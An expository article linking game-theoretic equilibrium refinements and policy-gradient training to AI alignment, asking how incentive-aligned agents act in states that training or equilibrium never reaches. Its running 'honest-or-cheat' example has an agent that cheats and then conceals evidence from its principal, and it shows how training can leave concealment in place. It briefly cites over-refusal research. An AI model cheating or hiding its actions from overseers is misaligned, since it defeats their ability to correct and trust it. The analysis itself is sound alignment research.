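# How incentive-aligned agents behave in states that equilibrium never reaches

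## Why equilibrium says little about states nobody reaches

Economists call a person who hands over a task the principal, and whoever carries it out the agent. The two may be an owner and a manager, a voter and a representative, or a user and an AI system. An agent may serve its principal well because of rewards and punishments, or because it wants what the principal wants. These two kinds of agent can act identically in ordinary situations, so a principal who only watches their behavior cannot tell them apart. They may act differently in situations that do not normally arise, such as the aftermath of a fraud that the threat of punishment has so far deterred.

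Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. Its central concept, Nash equilibrium, predicts a fair amount about the situations players reach and very little about the rest. Machine learning has a similar gap, because training shapes a program's behavior in the situations that training visits and affects its behavior elsewhere only indirectly, if at all. The arithmetic is nearly the same in both cases, since what happens in a situation counts only in proportion to the probability of reaching it.

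### Two reasons for good conduct

The classic worry about delegation is moral hazard, which *Teaming Up with AI* (2026) describes as an agent working less hard on the principal's project than it would on its own. The usual remedy is a contract. In the standard model, which *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) applies to AI, the principal announces a payment for each possible outcome, and the agent then picks the action with the highest expected utility under that schedule. The principal designs the schedule with this response in mind. The payments don't change the agent's own goals, but they make the action the principal wants the agent's best response, meaning the choice that serves it best given what everyone else does.

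Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, write the agent's goals and its rewards as separate terms. When the agent takes action $a$ in circumstances $\theta$, the payoffs are

$$\text{agent: } u(a,\theta)+R(a,\theta), \qquad \text{human: } v(a,\theta),$$

where $u$ is the agent's own preference and $R$ is the reward that the human attaches to the action. (In the full model $R$ may also depend on what the agent reports about itself.) An incentive-aligned agent is one whose good conduct is its best response to the rewards and penalties it faces: the good action maximizes $u+R$, whether or not it maximizes $u$. A preference-aligned agent ranks outcomes as its principal does, so $u$ orders them the way $v$ does and the good action needs no help from $R$.

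A setting that Bergemann and colleagues use throughout shows the size of the difference. The human wants the action $a$ to match $\theta$ and has payoff $-(a-\theta)^2$. The agent has a bias $b$ and payoff $-(a-\theta-b)^2$, so without intervention it picks $\theta+b$. Suppose the human knows $b$ and charges the agent $2b$ per unit of $a$. The agent's payoff becomes $-(a-\theta)^2$ plus terms that its choice cannot affect, so it picks $\theta$, just as an unbiased agent would with no charge. In a situation where nobody thought to impose the charge, the unbiased agent still picks $\theta$, but the biased agent picks $\theta+b$.

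LaCroix (2026) points out in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* that an agent with the same incentives as its principal can still inadvertently act against the principal's wishes when one of them knows something the other does not. Aligning the agent's preferences with the principal's does not determine what the agent knows, and an agent is likely to know least in an unfamiliar situation.

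Researchers also disagree somewhat about where an AI system's preferences come from. LaCroix holds that an artificial agent has no inherent values, only an objective function that people wrote and could not write completely. Bergemann and colleagues treat preferences as an opaque by-product of training, or as shorthand for whatever consistent pattern a system's choices show. Their account fits current language models better, since training begins with predicting text and nobody specifies the preferences that result. Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, avoid the question by saying that training "incentivizes" a behavior when the training signal locally raises its probability. This definition works for any trained model, whether or not the model reasons about rewards.

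### A threat that nobody carries out

Game theorists draw a game that unfolds over time as a tree. Each node is a position where a player or chance moves, each branch is a possible move, and each complete path ends in a payoff for every player. An information set is a group of positions that a player cannot tell apart when it must move. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) gives a small example in which chance flips a coin and a player earns 1 for naming the side that came up. A player that cannot see the coin has one information set containing two positions, and it earns 0.5 on average whatever it does. Seeing the coin splits that set into two, so the player can earn 1 every time.

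A strategy specifies an action, or probabilities over actions, for every information set a player owns, including those the strategy itself rules out. For example, a strategy of never cheating still specifies what to do after cheating. Machine learning researchers call a strategy a policy. A set of strategies is a Nash equilibrium when no player can gain by changing only its own strategy. The equilibrium path consists of the states that occur with positive probability when everyone plays the equilibrium, and all other states are unreached.

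An agent and a principal play a game in which both see every move. The agent can act honestly or cheat. If it cheats, the principal can overlook it or punish the agent. If the principal punishes the agent, the agent can repair the damage or conceal the evidence.

| Course of play | Agent's payoff | Principal's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 2 | 2 |
| Cheat, overlook | 3 | 0 |
| Cheat, punish, repair | 1 | 1 |
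| Cheat, punish, conceal | 1.5 | −1 |

Suppose the principal's strategy is to punish cheating and the agent's is to be honest. The agent's strategy must also specify what it would do after being punished, which we first take to be "repair." Honesty earns the agent 2, while cheating would lead to punishment and a payoff of 1 or 1.5, depending on what it did next, so no change of strategy helps the agent. The principal also earns 2, and switching from "punish" to "overlook" wouldn't change that, because the agent never cheats. These strategies are therefore a Nash equilibrium. If we replace "repair" with "conceal," the same comparisons hold, so the result is also a Nash equilibrium.

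These two equilibria look the same to an observer, but what keeps the agent honest differs greatly between them. Against an agent that would repair, the principal earns 1 by punishing and 0 by overlooking. Against an agent that would conceal, punishing loses the principal a point, so it would regret carrying out the threat. The equilibrium with "repair" is also flawed, because once punished, the agent would do half a point better by concealing. As Garrido-Merchán notes, Nash equilibrium permits such threats that aren't credible, and game theorists devised refinements such as subgame perfection to exclude them.

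The principal does not have to punish with certainty. If it punishes with probability $q$, the most an agent can get by cheating is $3(1-q)+1.5q$, which is at most 2 when $q$ is at least 2/3. Any such $q$, combined with any probability of concealing from 0 to 1, gives a Nash equilibrium in which the agent is honest and both players get 2. The game therefore has infinitely many equilibria with the same visible outcome. This pattern is common. Govindan and Wilson (2025) note in *Axiomatic Equilibrium Selection in Generic Extensive-Form Games* that when a game's payoffs contain no special coincidences, its equilibria produce only finitely many distinct outcomes. If such a game has infinitely many equilibria, infinitely many of them must share an outcome, and those differ only in what players would do in states they never reach.

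### Why the unreached state drops out

The reason is visible in the formula for expected payoff. Following Cao and Dang (2025), in *A Characterization of Nash Equilibrium in Behavioral Strategies through Local Sequential Rationality*, let $\beta$ stand for everyone's strategies and $\omega(h\mid\beta)$ for the probability that play passes through position $h$, which is the product of the probabilities of all the moves leading there. Player $i$'s expected payoff adds up its payoffs $u^i(z)$ at the end points $z$, each times the probability of ending there:

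$$u^i(\beta)=\sum_{z}u^i(z)\,\omega(z\mid\beta).$$

Pick one of player $i$'s information sets, $I$, and separate the paths that avoid it from the paths that go through it:

$$u^i(\beta)=\sum_{z\text{ avoiding }I}u^i(z)\,\omega(z\mid\beta)\;+\;\sum_{h\in I}\omega(h\mid\beta)\sum_{a}\beta^i_I(a)\,Q^i(h,a).$$

Here $\beta^i_I(a)$ is the probability that the player takes action $a$ at $I$, and $Q^i(h,a)$ is the payoff it can expect from then on. The player's behavior at $I$ appears only in the second sum, where it is multiplied by $\omega(h\mid\beta)$. If the probability of reaching $I$ is zero, all these factors are zero. The player's behavior at $I$ then has no effect on its expected payoff, so any action there is optimal, no matter how bad it would be if play reached $I$.

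In the cheating game, let $p$ be the probability of honesty and $c$ the probability of concealing after punishment. The agent's expected payoff is

$$2p+(1-p)\bigl[3(1-q)+q(1+0.5c)\bigr].$$

The only term containing $c$ is $(1-p)\,q\cdot 0.5c$, which is the probability of reaching the last position, times the half point at stake there, times $c$. This term is zero when $p=1$.

The definition of Nash equilibrium tests a strategy against every alternative plan, including a plan to cheat and then do whatever is best afterwards. But that alternative has its own entry for the last position. The original strategy's entry there affects neither side of the comparison, so the comparison cannot reveal a flaw in it. A theorem that Cao and Dang take from a standard microeconomics textbook generalizes this point. Strategies are a Nash equilibrium when each player's plan is optimal from every information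 set that play reaches with positive probability, given beliefs that follow Bayes' rule wherever the rule applies. The theorem places no condition on the other information sets.

Nash equilibrium requires players to act optimally in every state that play reaches with positive probability, but not in states it reaches with probability zero. The requirement holds even for a state reached once in a million games, where a mistake would lower the player's expected payoff by only a millionth of the loss in that state.

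### Three ways for a state to go unreached

A state can have probability zero because the strategy of the player who moves there avoids it, because another player's strategy avoids it, or because chance or the game's design never leads there. How much freedom Nash equilibrium leaves for behavior in that state depends on the reason.

Cao and Dang define a second probability of reaching a state, which leaves the player's own moves out of the product. If this probability is positive but the full probability is zero, play misses the state only because of the player's own plan. The agent's last position is such a state whenever the agent is honest and the principal would punish cheating, because one act of cheating can lead there and the principal cannot bring it about alone. Equilibrium puts no constraint on what the player does in such a state, since that conduct does not affect the player's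 own payoff and no other player can bring play there by changing strategy alone. If an agent has been deterred by fear of punishment but then cheats anyway, it is in this kind of state.

**Another player's deviation.** The principal chooses between overlooking and punishing only if the agent deviates by cheating. In a Nash equilibrium where the agent is honest, the only restriction on this choice is that the principal must punish with probability at least 2/3, as found above, because otherwise the agent would gain by cheating. The principal's own payoff adds no restriction.

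The cheating game has a second family of equilibria that shows the same thing from the agent's side. The agent cheats, the principal overlooks it, and the payoffs are 3 and 0. Play never reaches the last position because the principal does not punish. If the agent would conceal there with probability $c$, punishing would earn the principal $1-2c$ on average, so the principal has no reason to punish when $c$ is at least 1/2. The agent would do best to conceal every time at that position, but an agent that would repair in four cases out of ten is still in equilibrium. If play could reach a position only after two other players had both deviated, no single player's change of strategy would lead there, and equilibrium would place no limit on the agent's behavior at that position.

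This second kind is how unreached states determine what people see. *Robust Equilibria in Generic Extensive form Games* (2024) makes the general point that observed behavior depends on how robust the unobserved behavior is. Similarly, a contract may include a penalty for an outcome that the agent's chosen action never produces. The penalty is never imposed, but it may be the reason the agent chose that action.

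Another player's deviation also creates a problem of belief when the information set contains several positions. Milchtaich (2026), in *Agnostic Sequential Rationality*, considers a game in which player 1 plans to stay out but could enter by either of two moves, L and R, that player 2 cannot tell apart. If player 2 sees that player 1 has entered, Bayes' rule gives zero divided by zero, so it cannot determine how likely each move was. Player 2 can justify one reply by supposing that the move was R, and the opposite reply by supposing that it was L. A player's own deviation does not create this problem, because the player remembers its own moves and the other players' strategies still determine the probabilities of everything else.

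**Chance, or an event nobody modeled.** In a finite tree the convention is to give every chance outcome a positive probability, so a rare accident that can happen without any deviation is on the equilibrium path with a small weight. The zero comes back in two ways. One is technical: Milchtaich observes that when players have a continuum of moves, play may be certain to arrive at an information set of probability zero with nobody deviating. (If someone picks a point on a line at random, whichever point comes up had probability zero beforehand.)

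A state can also be out of equilibrium's reach because the person who drew the tree left out the event that leads to it, and this case matters more in practice. The tree then has no position to analyze, and no player's strategy specifies an action there. *Self-confirming Games* (2017) allows for such surprises by using a collection of trees, some richer than others, so that one player's move can make another player aware of an action it had not conceived of. Ordinary Nash equilibrium has no counterpart to this. Since no player can bring about the omitted event by changing strategy, nobody's incentives restrain conduct after it.

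### The same weight in training

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error: the program acts, receives rewards, and adjusts its policy to collect more of them. Policy gradient methods make the adjustment by working out which small change in the policy would raise expected reward fastest, and then making that change. In the simplest case the policy is a table with one probability $\pi(a\mid s)$ for each action $a$ in each state $s$. Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods*, give the derivative for that case:

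$$\frac{\partial V^{\pi}}{\partial \pi(a\mid s)}=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,d^{\pi}(s)\,Q^{\pi}(s,a).$$

$V^\pi$ is the policy's expected total reward, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected total after taking action $a$ in state $s$. The remaining factor, $d^\pi(s)$, is the share of discounted time that the policy spends in state $s$, and it plays the same role as the reach probability $\omega$ in the game. If the policy never visits $s$, the derivative is zero for every action there, good or bad.

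Practical algorithms usually weight states by visit counts, without discounting. *Analysis of On-Policy Policy Gradient Methods Under Distribution Mismatch* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) proves that, for policies stored in tables, training still converges to the best achievable reward. However, an unvisited state gets zero weight with or without discounting, and the proof assumes that play has a positive chance of beginning in any state. The training signal can also be weak in states the policy visits often. Under softmax, a common way of turning a table's scores into probabilities, the update includes the additional factor $\pi(a\mid s)$, so an action the policy rarely tries gets little correction even in those states.

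Without the assumption about starting states, the guarantee weakens. The 2019 paper shows that a gradient near zero implies a nearly optimal policy only if the policy's visits adequately cover the states that an optimal policy would visit. Even a fully optimal score measures only expected reward from the starting point, so a blunder in a state that play never enters does not lower it. A classical theorem of Bellman and Dreyfus, which the same paper cites, establishes that some policy is optimal from every state, but the training objective gives that policy the same score as many others that go wrong in states they never reach.

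In one version of the cheating game, the principal always punishes, and the agent is trained by very small gradient steps on its probabilities of honesty, $p$, and concealment, $c$. Both start at one half. Honesty then rises at rate $1-0.5c$ and concealment at rate $0.5(1-p)$. When $p$ reaches 1, $c$ has risen to $2-\sqrt2$, or about 0.59, and stops changing. If $p$ starts at 0.9 instead, $c$ ends at about 0.503. In both cases, concealment has the higher payoff at that position, and an agent fully trained on that choice would always conceal. What the trained agent would do there depends mostly on how it started and how long it kept cheating.

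Exploration, which here means occasional random cheating, keeps the weight above zero. If the agent cheats in one game out of a hundred forever, $c$ climbs all the way to 1, although this takes more than a hundred times as long as learning honesty did. The agent learns to conceal because concealing has the higher payoff. Training on more states brings an incentive-aligned agent's behavior closer to its incentives, which helps the principal only if the incentives in those states are good.

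### Tables and networks

So far each state has had its own entry, and an unvisited entry keeps the value it had before training began. Modern systems do not store policies this way. A neural network computes its output in every state from one shared set of numerical weights $\theta$, and a training step on one state changes weights that other states use as well. Write $f(s)$ for the network's output in state $s$ (a single number, for simplicity). A small step of size $\eta$ that trains the network on state $s$ changes the output in another state $s'$ by roughly

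$$\Delta f(s')\approx\eta\,K(s',s)\,G(s),\qquad K(s',s)=\nabla_\theta f(s')\cdot\nabla_\theta f(s).$$

$G(s)$ is the push that training gives to the output in the visited state $s$. $K$ measures how far $s$ and $s'$ depend on the same weights in the same way. In a table, different states use different entries, so $K$ is zero and training in $s$ doesn't affect the output in $s'$. In a network, $K$ is usually not zero, so training in $s$ also changes behavior in $s'$, even if the program has never visited $s'$.

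The shift does not depend on the rewards available in $s'$. In the cheating game, a network that learned honesty at the first move might become more inclined to repair at the last one, if its weights encode owning up as another case of honesty. It might equally become more inclined to conceal, if its weights encode a rule of picking the highest-payoff action in both positions. Neither the payoffs nor the agent's record of honest play is enough to tell which will happen.

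The similarity term $K$ seems fairly steady during training. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) reports that it stayed relatively stable throughout training in an experiment with handwritten digits. According to *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025), earlier work found a weaker version of this in language models: the relative influence of one input on others stays roughly the same during fine-tuning. The paper assumes that this influence carries over from pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, because fine-tuning involves comparatively few steps. It calls this a reasonable hypothesis but does not show it directly. If the hypothesis holds, a model's behavior in a state that its later training skipped depends heavily on which situations pretraining had already made it treat as similar.

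Measuring $K$ for a particular model is harder. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) uses this kind of analysis to study over-refusal, in which a language model trained to refuse harmful requests also refuses harmless ones. Computing $K$ directly was infeasible for a model with seven billion weights, so the researchers approximated it and looked only at the first token (a word or piece of a word) of each reply. For models of that size and larger, the practical way to learn how training changed behavior in an unvisited state is still to put the model in that state and observe what it does.

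## Selten's three-player game and what refinements settle

Refinements such as subgame perfection, which the economist Reinhard Selten proposed in 1965, rule out some Nash equilibria by requiring sensible behavior in unreached states. A subgame is a part of the game tree that starts at a single position, contains everything that can follow, and could be played as a game of its own. Strategies are subgame perfect when they form a Nash equilibrium in every subgame, including those that play never reaches under these strategies.

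If every player sees every move, backward induction finds these strategies by solving the last choice first and working back to the beginning. In the honest-or-cheat game, the agent would conceal after punishment, so the principal would overlook cheating. The agent would then get 2 from honesty and 3 from cheating, so it cheats. These choices form the game's only subgame-perfect equilibrium, because the honest equilibrium depends on a threat that the principal would not carry out.

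Suppose instead that the agent has the principal's payoffs. After punishment it would repair, for a payoff of 1 rather than −1. The principal would then gain by punishing, and the agent would start by being honest, for a payoff of 2. Backward induction now gives good conduct at all three positions, but shared payoffs alone don't guarantee this. Honesty combined with a plan to conceal is still a Nash equilibrium, because honesty already gives both players their best outcome and the plan for the last position is never carried out. Shared payoffs determine what the agent would want in that position, but predicting what it would do there also requires assuming that it chooses well in a position it never expected to reach. Garrido-Merchán identifies subgame perfection with Bellman's principle of optimality, which requires a single decision-maker's policy to be optimal from every state.

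### A game with no smaller games inside it

Subgame perfection can fail to rule out any equilibrium when players do not see every move. Selten showed this in *Reexamination of the Perfectness Concept for Equilibrium Points in Extensive Games* (1975) with an example in which three players each move at most once. Game theorists call it Selten's horse, after the shape of its tree. In the same paper, Selten conceded that he had used the word "perfect" too early and renamed his older condition "subgame perfect".

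Player 1 goes across or down. If player 1 goes across, player 2 also chooses between across and down, and the game ends if player 2 goes across. If either of them goes down, player 3 picks left or right without knowing which one did.

| Course of play | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 down, 3 left | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 down, 3 right | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 across, 2 down, 3 left | 0 | 0 | 1 |
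| 1 across, 2 down, 3 right | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 1 across, 2 across | 1 | 1 | 1 |

No part of this tree forms a smaller game. The only candidate starts at player 2's position, but it would contain only one of player 3's two positions, which player 3 cannot tell apart. Every Nash equilibrium of the horse is therefore subgame perfect.

*Taming selten's horse with impulse response* (Neugebauer, Sadrieh and Selten, 2025) sets out the game's two families of equilibria in full. In one, players 1 and 2 both go across, player 3 would pick right with probability at most 1/4, and everyone gets 1. In the other, player 1 goes down and player 3 picks right, for payoffs of 3, 2 and 2. Player 2 never gets to move in this second family, but the equilibrium requires that it would go across with probability at least 1/3.

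Player 2's plan to go across is a bad one. If player 2 did get to move, player 3 would pick right, so going down would pay player 2 four points and going across would pay it one. The plan doesn't lower player 2's payoff, because player 2 never gets to move, but it matters to player 1. If player 2 would go across with probability $x$, player 1 can expect $x+4(1-x)$ from going across, which is more than the 3 it gets from going down unless $x$ is at least 1/3.

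Players 1 and 2 rank the five outcomes in the same order, so player 2 is preference-aligned with player 1 by the definition used here. Player 2's planned move would still be bad for both of them. Nash equilibrium can therefore allow an agent to plan a bad move in an unreached state even when the agent wants what its principal wants.

### Trembling hands

Selten's remedy was to assume that players occasionally make mistakes. In a perturbed game, each player must take every action at each of their information sets with at least some small probability, and otherwise plays as well as possible. A trembling-hand perfect equilibrium is a limit of equilibria of perturbed games as these minimum probabilities shrink to zero. *Reexamination of the Perfectness Concept for Equilibrium Points in Extensive Games* proves that every finite game in which players remember their own past moves and information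 has at least one such equilibrium, and that all such equilibria are subgame perfect.

In the horse, suppose player 1 intends to go down but goes across by mistake with probability $\varepsilon$, and let $r$ be the probability that player 3 picks right. Player 2's choice then contributes

$$\varepsilon\,\bigl[x+4r(1-x)\bigr]$$

to its expected payoff. When $\varepsilon$ is zero, $x$ makes no difference. When $\varepsilon$ is positive, however small, and $r$ is close to 1, player 2 wants $x$ as low as the trembles allow. Player 1 can then expect nearly 4 from going across, so it stops going down, and the whole arrangement comes apart. No equilibrium of a perturbed game lies near the second family. The family in which players 1 and 2 both go across survives.

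Everyone is worse off in the equilibria that survive. Player 2's foolish plan to go across kept player 1 going down, which gave player 3 a reason to pick right. When player 2 chooses well, player 1 goes across, player 3 does better by switching to left, and the players get 1 each instead of 3, 2 and 2. Improving player 2's choice in an unreached state therefore changed which states are reached.

Neugebauer and colleagues ran experiments on the game at the University of Magdeburg between 2010 and 2021. In each period, participants chose how often to make each move, and a computer then ran the game 100 times. Some participants changed partners between periods, while others stayed in the same group of three.

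| Setting | Outcome 1, 1, 1 (perfect) | Outcome 3, 2, 2 (imperfect) |
|---|---|---|
| Changing partners, 50 periods | 17% | 37% |
| Changing partners, longer sessions | 16% | 41% |
| Fixed groups, longer sessions | 10% | 73% |

Player 2's choices don't fit the equilibrium that Selten thought unreasonable, even though these figures seem to support it. More than half of those choices gave going across a probability below 1/3, which neither family of equilibria allows, and with changing partners the most common choice was never to go across. People in that role mostly planned to go down, which was the sensible move. In about a quarter of plays, player 1 went down and player 3 picked right while player 2 was planning to go down, so player 1 could have earned 4 instead of 3 by going across. A player 1 who always goes down never sees what player 2 would have done, and can hold a wrong belief about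 it indefinitely. Game theorists call such play a self-confirming equilibrium, in which each player does well given its beliefs and those beliefs are right about everything it observes.

Neugebauer and colleagues favor another explanation, that participants were drawn to outcomes that paid the group well. If player 2 always goes down, player 3 always picks right and player 1 splits its moves evenly, average payoffs are 3.5, 3 and 1, so nobody gets less than in the perfect equilibrium. Each explanation could be true of some groups. Either way, trembling-hand perfection predicted experienced players' behavior poorly, even in a game with three moves.

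### Which mistakes are likelier

Trembles determine player 2's move but only partly determine player 3's. In the surviving equilibria, player 3 never moves. If it gets a turn, player 1 or player 2 has made a mistake, and player 3's best reply depends on which one did. Let $\mu$ be the probability player 3 assigns to player 1 having gone down. Player 3's expected payoff is $2\mu$ from right and $1-\mu$ from left, so left is better when $\mu$ is below 1/3.

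If player 1 slips with probability $\varepsilon_1$ and player 2 with probability $\varepsilon_2$, Bayes' rule gives

$$\mu=\frac{\varepsilon_1}{\varepsilon_1+(1-\varepsilon_1)\,\varepsilon_2}.$$

When both probabilities are tiny, only their ratio matters. If player 2 slips more than about twice as often as player 1, $\mu$ is below 1/3 and player 3 picks left. If the two slip equally often, mistakes alone would make $\mu$ equal 1/2, and player 3 would prefer right, which would tempt player 2 to go down on purpose. In the perturbed game's equilibrium, player 2 therefore goes down about twice as often as player 1 slips, and player 3 picks right a quarter of the time. As the slips vanish, player 3 always picks left under the first assumption about mistakes and still picks right a quarter of the time under the second, and nothing in the payoffs favors either assumption.

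David Kreps and Robert Wilson made these beliefs an explicit part of the solution in 1982. Their concept, sequential equilibrium, consists of strategies and a belief at every information set. Each player's plan must be optimal from every information set onward, given the belief held there. The beliefs must also be consistent, meaning they are the limit of the beliefs that Bayes' rule produces as strategies that give every action positive probability approach the equilibrium strategies. *Game Theory* (2015), an open-access textbook, gives the theorems that every sequential equilibrium is subgame perfect and that every finite game has one.

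In the horse, sequential equilibrium rejects player 2's bad plan without any argument about beliefs, since player 2 knows exactly where it is. For player 3, the consistency requirement excludes nothing. Depending on how fast $\varepsilon_1$ and $\varepsilon_2$ shrink relative to each other, $\mu$ can approach any number from 0 to 1, and every value from 0 to 1/3 supports an equilibrium in which player 3 picks left. The definition also doesn't say how to find a suitable sequence of strategies. *A Characterization of Sequential Equilibrium through ε-Perfect γ-Sequential Equilibrium* (2025) aims to provide a method. It does prove that, once beliefs are consistent, sequential rationality can be verified by checking that no player could gain by changing its choice at any one information set.

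In the honest-or-cheat game, the result can depend heavily on how players slip. Selten's trembles happen separately at each move, so the agent chooses afresh after punishment and conceals. If players instead slip between whole plans, the refinement is called normal-form perfection. Suppose the agent means to be honest, and that when it slips it usually follows the plan "cheat, then repair" and only rarely "cheat, then conceal." Punishing is then the principal's best reply to cheating, which restores the honest equilibrium. More generally, a normal-form perfect equilibrium need not even be subgame perfect, as Etessami (2014) notes in *The complexity of computing a (quasi-)perfect equilibrium*.

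Roger Myerson's proper equilibrium (1978) closes this loophole by ranking mistakes. If one mistake lowers a player's payoff more than another, its probability can be at most a tiny fraction of the other's, and that fraction goes to zero in the limit. Against a principal who punishes, "cheat, then repair" earns the agent half a point less than "cheat, then conceal," so it must be far less likely. The principal then loses on average by punishing, which again rules out the honest equilibrium.

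Properness assumes that players take more care to avoid mistakes that would lower their payoffs more. That seems reasonable for a person who is concentrating, but less so for a fault in a machine. Properness also compares only mistakes by the same player. In Selten's horse, each player has two actions and therefore only one possible mistake, so properness adds nothing, and player 3 still has to guess whether player 1 or player 2 is more prone to mistakes.

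Refinements also differ on whether a player should allow for its own future mistakes. In Selten's version, often called extensive-form perfection, it does. In Eric van Damme's quasi-perfect equilibrium (1984), each player allows for everyone else's mistakes but assumes that it will make none itself from now on. Jean-François Mertens devised a voting game in which the two concepts give different results. Two players vote in secret on which of them will do an easy task, and both get 1 if it goes right and 0 if it goes wrong. If each votes for itself, a coin toss decides. If each votes for the other, an outsider does the task without fail.

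Let $e_1$ and $e_2$ be the players' probabilities of botching the task, and suppose player 2 votes for itself. Player 1's expected payoff is $1-(e_1+e_2)/2$ if it votes for itself and $1-e_2$ if it votes for player 2, so it should defer to player 2 when $e_1 > e_2$. If player 2 votes for player 1, deferring is better still because it brings in the outsider. Under extensive-form perfection, at least one player therefore votes for the other. Under quasi-perfection, each player treats its own error rate as zero and votes for itself.

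Mertens counted the example in favor of quasi-perfection because voting for the other player is never better, and sometimes worse, than voting for yourself and then doing the task correctly. *Perfect Quasi-Perfect Equilibrium* (Blume and Meier, 2019) confirms that extensive-form perfection can permit plans that are weakly dominated in this way. But an agent that does make mistakes has good reason to hand work to a more reliable colleague. Which concept is better depends on whether the trembles describe actual errors or serve only as a mathematical test of an equilibrium.

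These differences arise only in games whose payoffs contain special coincidences. In *On the Equivalence Between (Quasi-)Perfect and Sequential Equilibrium*, Pimienta and Shen use an earlier theorem by Blume and Zame to show that extensive-form perfect, quasi-perfect and sequential equilibrium are equivalent in generic games, meaning those without such coincidences. Coincidences are common in practice, though, because any game that ends in a plain win or loss gives the same payoff at many end points.

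### What a surprising move says about the player

All these concepts assume that a surprise is a slip that has no bearing on what the same player will do next. This is a strong assumption, and it is hardest to defend in the centipede game, which Robert Rosenthal introduced in a 1981 paper. In a short version, player A starts with 1 point and player B with 0. They alternate for up to four turns, starting with A. On each turn, the player can stop the game or pass. A player who passes loses 1 point, and the other player gains 3.

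| Where the game ends | A's points | B's points |
|---|---|---|
| A stops at turn 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B stops at turn 2 | 0 | 3 |
| A stops at turn 3 | 3 | 2 |
| B stops at turn 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Nobody stops | 5 | 4 |

At turn 4, B does better by stopping. Knowing this, A would stop at turn 3, B would stop at turn 2, and so A stops at turn 1. The players get 1 and 0 when they could have had 5 and 4.

The difficulty is in B's reasoning at turn 2, where B is supposed to stop because A would stop at turn 3. But B has a turn only because A has just passed, which the argument rules out. Let $s$ be the probability that A would pass again. Passing now and stopping at turn 4 gives B an expected payoff of $2+3s$, while stopping now gives 3, so passing is better if $s$ is above 1/3. If trembles are independent, $s$ is tiny and B should stop, but $s$ may be large if A passed for some lasting reason. If A expects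 B to think this way, A has a selfish reason to pass at turn 1.

In 1995, Robert Aumann defended backward induction by proving that common knowledge of rationality leads to the backward-induction outcome in games where players see every move and payoffs contain no ties. Common knowledge means that everyone knows something, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Under Aumann's definition, a rational player never follows a plan that it knows to be worse than another at any position in the game tree, including positions that nobody will reach. He described common knowledge of rationality as an ideal that real players seldom meet.

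His critics mostly accepted the proof but questioned what it implies about B at turn 2. Ken Binmore argued that a rational player has to consider what others would conclude if it did something unexpected, and that common knowledge of what will happen cannot determine this. Philip Reny had already shown that in many such games, including the centipede, players cannot keep sharing a belief in each other's rationality at every position. Once A passes, at least one player has to give up some belief. Robert Stalnaker traced the gap to how players revise their beliefs, since they can all be rational and know it without having any particular rule for explaining surprises. Backward induction follows if they never count a surprising move against a player's later rationality, but it need not follow otherwise.

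The critics have the better case about what happens in unreached states. Aumann's theorem explains why play between ideal players would stop at turn 1, but the theorem's premise is already false by the time B has to move. Rosenthal had proposed treating such a game as a one-person decision problem, in which the player assigns its own probabilities to every later choice and works backward from them. On that approach, the size of $s$ depends on the actual opponent, and evidence can help to estimate it.

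Under forward induction, which Elon Kohlberg and Jean-François Mertens brought to prominence in 1986, players interpret an unexpected move as part of a deliberate, sensible plan wherever they can. Suppose player 1 can stay out, which gives both players 2, or enter a second stage in which each player names A or B without seeing the other's choice. If both name A, player 1 gets 3 and player 2 gets 1. If both name B, player 1 gets 1 and player 2 gets 3. A mismatch gives both nothing. In one equilibrium, player 1 stays out because both would name B after entry. This equilibrium is subgame perfect and also survives trembles. But player 1 gives up 2 by entering, and naming B could then earn it at most 1. Entering makes sense only if player 1 plans to name A, so player 2 should also name A, and player 1 should enter.

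Forward induction helps less in the honest-or-cheat game. Suppose a principal has credibly promised to punish cheating and the agent cheats anyway. With the payoffs in the table, the agent does better than honesty only if it is overlooked, so it must have expected to be. Once the principal punishes, both remaining outcomes are worse for the agent than the 2 it gave up, so no sensible plan leads there. The agent slipped, misjudged the principal, or has different payoffs from those in the table. It will probably conceal if it slipped or misjudged, but if its payoffs are different, its next move can't be predicted from the table.

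A state that only an unusual agent could reach is therefore a state where the assumed motives predict little, and this applies to good motives as much as to bad ones. Suppose a principal is 95% sure that its agent shares its preferences and would cheat only by accident, once in a thousand games. The other 5% goes to a selfish agent that always cheats. If the principal then sees cheating, the probability that the agent shares its preferences falls to

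$$\frac{0.95\times0.001}{0.95\times0.001+0.05\times1}\approx 0.02.$$

An agent with the principal's preferences would repair the damage, but this agent almost certainly doesn't share them. If this kind of agent conceals the damage, the principal loses nearly one point on average by punishing. Having chosen a mostly trustworthy agent hardly helps the principal in this state, although it helps a great deal in ordinary play.

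### Random exploration as trembling

An ε-greedy learner usually takes the action it rates best, but with a small probability ε it deliberately takes a random one. Garrido-Merchán claims that such a learner implicitly targets Selten's equilibrium concept, trembling-hand perfection. The paper pairs properness with Boltzmann exploration, in which an action becomes rarer the worse the learner rates it. The general idea is older. McDonald and Wagner had proposed computing trembling-hand perfect equilibria with simulated annealing, a search method that accepts worse moves at random, and using those moves as the trembles.

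The argument for the 2026 claim rests on a small example. Two players choose at the same time, the first between $a$ and $b$ and the second between $c$ and $d$. Both get 0 if they choose $a$ and $d$, and 1 otherwise. Three pairs of choices are Nash equilibria, including $a$ with $c$. If the second player picks $d$ by accident one time in a hundred, $a$ earns 0.99 and $b$ earns 1, so the first player switches to $b$. By the same reasoning, the second player settles on $c$. Only $b$ with $c$ remains stable under these accidental choices, called trembles, and learners that explore should end up there.

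This is an illustration, not a theorem about learning, and the match is only a "structural analogy," the weakest grade in the paper's table of correspondences. The claim assumes that the learners settle on mutual best responses, but according to the same paper, no rule by which players learn without knowing each other's payoffs reaches Nash equilibrium in every game.

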